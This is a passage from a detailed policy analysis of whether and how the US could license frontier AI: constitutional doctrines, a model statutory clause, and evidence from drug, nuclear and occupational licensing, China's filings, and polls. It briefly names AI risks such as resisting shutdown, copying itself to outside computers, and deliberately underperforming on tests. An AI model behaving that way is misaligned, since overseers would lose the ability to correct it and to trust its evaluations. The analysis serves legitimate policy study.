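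The provision would probably survive anyway. The FCC's subsidies cover an "evolving level" of service, and the challengers said this let the commission redefine its own program. Kagan replied that Congress had to allow for new technology, or the program would still be paying for landlines. The commission also remained bound by the statute's other criteria, such as whether a service is essential and affordable. A court could similarly read "advanced" in light of the dangers the sponsors list, which include subverting shutdown commands and unauthorized cyberattacks. Supporters can also cite a 1790 law, mentioned in Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence, that let officials grant licenses to trade with Indian tribes "to any proper person", a less specific standard than a modern AI bill is likely to contain.

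Opponents can answer that the threshold in an AI licensing law is more than a detail, because it determines who needs the government's permission to do business. If the secretary sets it, members of Congress can take credit for controlling AI and blame the secretary for unpopular decisions. This is a good reason for Congress to set the threshold itself, but weaker evidence that the Court would strike down the law, since opponents would need to win over two of the six justices who upheld the FCC's program.

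The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, avoids the delegation problem by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations in its text and letting the secretary of energy only propose a replacement for Congress to approve. That approval would have to be an ordinary law, passed by both chambers and sent to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't skip that process by letting one chamber overrule an official.

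A number in the statute is not always enough, however. Kagan pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would contain a number without restraining the agency. Likewise, a bill could set the threshold at exactly 10^26 and still let the agency refuse a license for any reason. Congress has to supply standards for who gets a license as well as for who needs one.

### Old statutes and new powers

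The leading case on the major questions doctrine is *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency read this as permission to shift the country's power generation away from coal. The Court ruled 6–3 against the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Major Questions Doctrine* explains that an agency must show "clear congressional authorization" when it claims power of extraordinary breadth or economic and political significance. The National Association of Attorneys General quotes the Court's objection that the agency had discovered "an unheralded power" in a "long-extant statute".

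In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court applied similar skepticism to the president. Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. On February 20 the Court held, again by six to three, that the act does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority disagreed about why, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) emphasizes.

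| Justices | Does the act authorize tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to emergency statutes and to tariffs that affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs |

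Only three justices relied on the doctrine, but it could still stop a president from licensing AI under an old law. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all voted against the agency in *West Virginia*, and Kavanaugh defends applying the doctrine to domestic policy. If the Court saw licensing as domestic policy, six justices might apply the doctrine, and the other three could reject a strained reading of the law without it.

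A new licensing law would be much safer than relying on an existing statute, because the major questions doctrine is a rule for reading unclear statutes. If Congress writes that nobody may release certain AI systems without a license, judges don't have to guess whether it meant to require one. The doctrine could still limit how the agency uses vaguer parts of the law. For example, if the law covered only public release but let the agency "take other steps necessary for safety", and the agency used that phrase to require licenses for training, labs would cite *West Virginia v. EPA* and probably win.

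### Licensing by executive order

Aguirre has suggested that the executive branch could begin oversight and licensing by order, without waiting for Congress. The day after Trump signed the June 2026 order, Aguirre called it an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the administration's earlier "brief flirtation" with licensing, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had likened their plans to an "FDA for AI".

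Trump's executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its framework. Linklaters' *New US AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns that presidents can easily revise their orders, so he could delete that clause at any time. But to require licenses, he would still need authority from an existing statute or the Constitution.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is an obvious candidate for licensing authority. The Mercatus Center explains that the president's powers under it depend on the definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security and "any directly related activity". Defending computer networks against AI would easily qualify. But the act mainly lets the president put government orders first, allocate materials and facilities, and collect information from industry. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the information power to make developers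 report large training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could bring the reports back. To require licenses, officials would have to argue that allocating "facilities" includes denying computing power to an unlicensed lab. The text might support that reading, but the Supreme Court warned against such broad readings in *West Virginia*.

The wording of the emergency powers act fits licensing better, because it expressly lets the president act through "licenses" and prohibit transactions. Tariffs failed in court partly because the act never mentions them. However, the act applies only when the threat comes primarily from abroad and a foreign country or citizen has an interest in the property involved. When an American lab sells a model to an American retailer, officials would have to find that interest in a foreign shareholder or supplier, and a court would probably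 conclude that they were using a sanctions law to license domestic software. The act also exempts informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

Export controls have the firmest legal basis because Congress plainly authorized licenses for exports. But the export rules may not cover hosted models. Even if they do, a lab that could check its customers' nationality would need a license only for its foreign users. Anthropic could not check this in June.

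National security is the administration's best argument for going further. In 2025 Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field, because Congress normally wants the president to have flexibility there. An AI system that can break into power companies is more clearly a security threat than a trade deficit is. Roberts answered in the tariff case that presidents with emergency powers are tempted to find emergencies, and that dozens declared under the 1977 act were still in force. He also stressed that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce inside the country, so an order that licensed domestic releases would face much the same difficulty.

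Aguirre's suggestion therefore works for oversight but not for licensing. A president can invite voluntary tests, demand reports, control exports and refuse to buy unapproved models for federal agencies. A lab that wants government contracts might treat approval as compulsory, but it could legally release an unapproved model to everyone else.

### Who decides what "autonomous" means

Suppose Congress requires a license for "autonomous" systems without defining the word, and the agency applies the requirement to an AI agent whose manager approves only the day's plan. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court would have accepted the agency's reading of the unclear term if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now choose the best reading themselves, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

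The Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation of a statute is especially useful if the agency adopted it early and has not changed it. An AI licensing agency that updated its interpretation of "autonomy" every year would be doing its job well, but the changes would weaken its position in court. Appeals courts in different regions could also disagree, leaving a lab unsure whether it needed a license until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

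Congress can avoid most judicial second-guessing of what "autonomous" means by expressly telling the agency to define the word. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its reasoning. The Supreme Court gave the example of a statute that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. But this approach raises the nondelegation problem again, because an agency free to define "autonomous" needs guidance from Congress on what the definition is for.

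Congress could also make a license depend on questions of fact, on which courts still defer to agencies, rather than on the meaning of disputed words. Whether an agent broke into a practice network is a question of fact, much like whether a bridge obstructs ships, so even Justice Gorsuch might accept a license that depended on it. The comparison is imperfect because examiners choose the network. A lab that failed on one network but would have passed on another could argue that the agency had made policy by choosing the test.

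### A clause that would answer most of the objections

In plain words, the central clause of a licensing law might read:

1. Nobody may release a covered system to the public without a license from the Authority.
2. A covered system is an AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train and can do any of the following without a person approving each step: break into a computer network, copy itself to outside computers, or prevent its operator from shutting it down.
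3. Before release, the Authority shall test every system above that figure for these abilities, using methods it has published. It shall define "approving each step" by rule, so as to cover systems that could cause mass deaths or $1 billion in damage before a person could intervene.
4. The Authority shall grant the license if the developer shows, under published standards, that such harm is very unlikely. Otherwise it shall refuse.
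5. The Authority may move the figure in paragraph 2 between 10^25 and 10^27. It may lower the figure only on published evidence that systems below it have the listed abilities, and raise it only on published evidence that systems just above it lack them.
6. In an emergency the Authority may add an ability to the list for 150 days. The addition then lapses unless Congress enacts it.
7. This law does not authorize a license for anything else.

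Paragraph 1 answers the major questions objection by expressly creating the license. Paragraph 3 addresses *Loper Bright* by having the Authority define the hardest term, and addresses nondelegation by stating the definition's purpose. The 150 days come from trade law, which lets the president impose a temporary surcharge of up to 15% on imports for that long. Roberts cited that limit as an example of how Congress delegates when it means to. Gorsuch might still object to "very unlikely", but Congress would gain little by specifying a precise probability that nobody can measure.

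The clause leaves the Authority much less flexibility. If algorithms improved as fast as in the image-recognition study Aguirre cites, the Authority could not lower the figure any further after about two and a half years. A narrow virology model trained with little compute would never need a license. The list also omits help with biological weapons, because tests for it are harder to defend under the First Amendment. Congress could add that ability in a separate paragraph, so that a court could strike down that paragraph without affecting the rest.

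Paragraph 7 would stop the Authority from extending the license to training or internal use, even after another incident like OpenAI's in July. Congress would need to write a separate license for training, with its own containment standards. The emergency power also lasts only 150 days, a short time for a Congress that has yet to pass any of the frontier AI bills before it. Congress could guarantee itself a vote within that period, as it has done for some trade agreements, but if the vote failed, the Authority would have to stop requiring licenses for a danger it had already found.

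## Evidence on whether licensing works and what it costs

A licensing law could survive every court challenge and still do more harm than good. No country has licensed AI based on its autonomy, so the evidence comes from other licensed activities and from China, which reviews chatbots before public release.

### Drug approval

Congress rewrote American drug law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly abroad, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer had a deadline for its decisions. The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the change in 1973. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is hostile to the agency, explains that Peltzman used data from 1948–1962 to build a statistical model predicting how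 many new drugs would appear each year. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes in the 1960s. Later research therefore used Britain as a control, because its drug industry drew on the same science under lighter rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By this comparison, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold American decline.

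The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law, which let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. An examiner, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The weak rule worked because one official was stubborn, and an AI licensing regime should not depend on having an official like her.

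In 1992 Congress brought back time targets and let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe lost at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the paper's data. If the finding is right, approvals are riskiest in the last weeks before a deadline, which is a reason to allow an AI licensing authority one extension rather than let it rush.

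How strict approval should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The usual statistical standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed that error against the deaths caused by rejecting a drug that does work. They estimated that the best standard for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, would accept a chance of about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual 2.5%.

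The same reasoning gives a break-even point for AI. Suppose that delaying an agent by 60 days costs its users $500 million in lost benefits, and that the catastrophe the authority fears would cost $1 trillion. The delay at least breaks even if the review lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points (1 in 2,000) or more. Drug regulators can estimate both the harm and the benefit of a delay, because trials and hospital records show how many patients recover and how many die. An AI authority would have to guess how much a review lowers the risk, and even a sincere official's guess could be ten times too high or too low.

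*Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, adds two recent cases in which easing approval helped. After regulatory barriers fell in 2017, more companies entered the generic drug market and prices dropped. Mulligan also finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Those vaccines still had to pass large trials, so the case is better evidence for faster testing than for no testing.

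Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn against copying the drug model too simply. An AI product is harder to define than a pill, its possible harms are less well understood, and several companies may share responsibility for it. Two findings from the drug studies do apply to AI: delay also harms people, and deadlines and staffing affect how many.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of licensing often point to nuclear power, where approval has been slow and expensive. NuScale applied for certification of its small-reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in early 2023. The company said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing the application. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

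Approval was a smaller part of the delay at Vogtle in Georgia, where two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. The owners applied for a license in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Building the reactors took most of the next 12 years and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Inspections and design changes that need approval also slow construction, so regulation caused more delay than the four years of review.

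*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the American increase. Indirect costs, such as supervising labor, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Costs can therefore fall under licensing, though the American record suggests that they often won't.

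Nuclear power's safety record is good but hard to credit to licensing alone. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, three months after it began commercial operation with a valid license. The containment building, which regulators required, prevented a disaster by keeping nearly all the radioactive material inside, and studies have found no clear effect on public health. For AI, this favors licensing conditions on how labs isolate their models, since isolation still helps when tests have missed a problem.

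Excessive caution can also cause deaths. According to Our World in Data, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal has caused about 25. Rules that made a utility build a coal plant instead of a reactor would probably have increased deaths. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it delayed a model that helps defenders find software flaws when attackers already had one almost as good.

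### Licensed occupations

Economists can measure the effects of occupational licenses better than those of reactor licenses, because American states differ in which jobs they license. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) used a survey of workers and found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. *Occupational Licensing*, a 2015 White House review, estimated that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%. Stricter licensing improved quality in only two of the 12 studies the review examined.

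Midwives are an important exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) uses the different dates at which states and cities began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940 to estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. Patients had no way to judge a midwife's skill beforehand, and a bad one could kill them. Some Americans have also needed a license to work as florists, a job in which poor work doesn't carry that risk.

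Frontier AI resembles midwifery in this respect, because the people harmed by a dangerous model can't inspect it and may not be its customers. But these studies cover trades with thousands of small competitors, many of them licensed by boards of people already in the trade. They are better evidence about a broad license for everyone who runs an agent than about a license for a few frontier labs. A rule requiring every retailer to qualify before using a purchasing agent would probably raise prices and keep small shops out, and it might not improve safety.

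### China's review of generative AI

China is the only major country with years of experience reviewing general-purpose AI before release. Its rules took effect in August 2023 and cover public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must complete a "filing", while one that builds an application on an already filed model needs only a "registration".

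For a filing, the company tests its model and submits the results with its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data. A provincial office reviews the application, then sends it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, for review. Tech Jacks Solutions, a private vendor, reports that a filing takes three to six months and requires more than 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 500 questions check that the model refuses what it should, and another 500 check that it answers what it should. Registration takes two to three months at the provincial office.

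MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert counted 48 more in January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and another 72 in March and April. The total reached 988 on June 30, which implies 120 more in May and June. Another 598 applications had been registered by then.

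With 240 filings in six months and each review taking three to six months, China's regulators would have had roughly 120 to 240 successful applications under review at any time. The American authority for the top tier would have about five. A government can therefore run compulsory review on a large scale, but these counts can't establish how strict China's review is because they include only the services that passed.

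ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* shows that specialists also disagree about whether the process is a license. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many companies now only have to register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan says that in practice regulators began treating registration more like licensing. The difference matters most to a company whose application is stuck, because in Sheehan's account it must wait for an official's approval.

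China's process tests for the wrong things if the concern is autonomy. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds that the 2024 draft standard mainly targets content the Communist Party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power. A model can pass by answering questions acceptably, without anyone checking whether it can break into a network or copy itself. The clearest lesson for Americans is that an office that already reviews a model's answers for safety can easily be told to review them for politics.

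### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

In June 2023, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, one of the best-known cases against licensing. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training got cheaper, that monitoring would have to become "increasingly draconian" and would need unprecedented international cooperation.

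They note that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which was trained on 384 chips for 60 days. They estimate that such a model costs less than $1 million to train. At the hourly prices they list, it would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore depends on a low price or a bulk discount, but their point holds even at the higher figure.

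A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halves about every 15 months. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight and a half years. If costs fell by the factor of 2.5 a year that Aguirre cites, it would take five years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a license limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but say it would gain "a few years of time" at most.

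Their argument applies to licensing as a way to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it is much weaker against licensing as a way to make leading labs careful. The few American companies at the frontier have offices, lawyers and a great deal to lose. A license requirement could have made OpenAI isolate its tests properly before the Hugging Face attack, even if criminals elsewhere ignored the law.

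Cheaper training and open models don't change that, because the newest and least understood systems will still appear first in the richest labs. But they do make licensing ineffective against misuse, because once anyone can download a model that helps attackers, refusing a license to another model with the same ability protects almost nobody.

The value of a few years' delay depends on the danger. If defenders get the best models first, they can repair software before attackers catch up. Biological threats have no equivalent of a software update, so the delay would help only if governments used it to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

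### Competition

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that licensing would concentrate the industry, which would create its own dangers. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses the same model to screen résumés, one applicant can be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also gain more influence over what people read and believe, and more power over regulators. Timothy B. Lee had warned of entrenchment a month earlier in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

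The two objections conflict, since a license that everyone can evade can't keep anyone out of the market. Both can still be partly true if licensing keeps out honest startups but not criminals. The top tier of the market, though, is already concentrated even without licensing, because competing there costs more than $1 billion a year.

For a company that can afford the application fee, waiting would matter more than the fee. A lab with expenses of $1 billion a year would spend about $160 million during a 60-day wait, almost 40 times a fee of $4.2 million. Much of that money would still pay for useful research, but the lab would earn nothing from the new model while it waited. OpenAI could rely on revenue from its previous model, but a newcomer might have no previous model to sell. The authority could offset this disadvantage by reviewing first-time applicants before others and giving them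 free access to its tests.

If training became cheaper and the compute threshold stayed fixed, increasingly capable models would fall below it. Small companies could compete without a license, but licensing would protect the public less. Lowering the threshold would restore both the protection and the burden on small companies. The case for a narrow license is strongest while frontier models remain expensive to train, and Congress should require the authority to reconsider the effect on competition each time it changes the threshold.

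### The ability of regulators to judge AI

Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in a 2024 law review article. In their Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they doubt that licensing is feasible and expect it to be slow to set up. They also warn that a new "super-regulator" would overlap with agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields, and that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no obvious meaning. They see more promise in reports of harmful incidents and in outside audits overseen by government, which would inform officials without requiring a much larger government.

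Limiting the license to a few labs addresses some of these problems. An authority that reviews 30 models a year needs perhaps 80 specialists, and it has little reason to interfere with the agencies that regulate loans or medical devices. It still has to define which systems the license covers, however small the industry is. Cheaper training also adds to the workload, because more developers can build a covered system.

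Incident reports are a good way to learn about frequent, survivable harms, such as an agent sometimes ordering the wrong groceries, but a poor way to learn about a first catastrophe, because they come after the harm. Audits avoid that weakness, but they face the same shortage of experts and good tests as licensing. Guha and colleagues therefore make a strong case for building audits and reporting before licensing, but a weaker case for doing without licensing.

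Lee pointed out that a deceptive system could appear less capable than it is on any kind of test. In May 2023, he advised waiting a year or two and funding research in the meantime. More than three years later, evaluators have much better tests for hacking, but they still can't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that a license is especially insufficient if it covers only systems above some level of capability. That is true if the goal is to address all AI harms. Such a license would do nothing about a biased hiring program, for example, so Congress would need other laws for that.

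### Work abroad, work inside labs, and the race with China

If the law applied to sales, a lab that moved to another country would still need a license to sell its model to Americans. It would not need a license to train, so a training license is more likely to push work abroad. There are only a few top-tier labs, so losing even one would be serious. But none could leave quickly, because each depends on huge data centers and on staff who would not all want to move. Cheaper training would make moving easier, since a smaller data center is easier to build somewhere else.

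A license required only for release would encourage developers to keep models inside the lab, which is easier than moving abroad. Having few firms makes this worse, because so much capability would be concentrated where outsiders can't see it. Open models don't help, because the public learns from them only what last year's systems could do. Requiring a license for training and internal use as well would fix this, but it would also make moving abroad more attractive.

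Fear of losing to China has already shaped policy. The Hoover Institution recounts that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 executive order because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. This objection is stronger when only a few firms are developing frontier AI, since a license that slowed them would slow all American progress at the frontier.

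How much licensing would slow labs depends on whether they can train the next model while the authority reviews the last one. If they can, a 60-day review delays customers' access by 60 days but research by much less. China's filing process reportedly takes longer than 60 days, but labs can keep training during the review, so its example doesn't show that requiring a license to train would cause little delay.

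Delaying a release could also slow foreign labs that distill American models, but only until the model goes on sale. A short review before release therefore seems acceptable, while an open-ended pause on training would give up much more.

### Public support

Americans strongly favor government checks on AI, but pollsters have rarely asked explicitly about licensing. The closest questions are in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

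| Poll | Respondents | Proposal in the question | Result | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Tests for AI that makes important decisions about people; a program that failed "would not be approved for general use" | 79% favor, 20% oppose | License |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Companies must "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" | 76% yes, 12% no | Burden of proof on the developer |
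| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies "required to submit them for government safety review" before release, or free to choose | 65% required, 22% voluntary | Compulsory testing |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block a release "if it is found to pose a risk" | 80% support | Blocking power |

The first poll is the most informative because respondents read arguments on both sides before answering. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against testing convincing, but most people still favored testing. The Program for Public Consultation found almost the same level of support in 2024, at 81%. But its question concerned software that decides on loans, jobs and benefits, which is mostly outside the top tier.

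The other results need more caution. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, listed its question after one about AI helping to make weapons or blackmailing users, and its own question did not mention any cost. AIPI also campaigns for stronger rules. A law like S. 2938, with tests that developers do not have to pass, would fit the description in AIPI's question.

In AIPI's poll, support for a temporary ban on more powerful systems also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over required safeguards. Congress would learn more from a poll that offered a license, an audit and a power to block side by side than from any of these polls.

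Surveys with broader questions found similar results. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Respondents did not have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China.

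People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of respondents thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating AI, the same share as were concerned about everyday use of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

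Verasight found that 43% of adults think the AI industry's proposals for regulation are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% think they mainly protect the public. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the company.

MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, but Congress may no longer be able to guarantee that such an agency stays bipartisan. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could almost certainly fire the other party's members.
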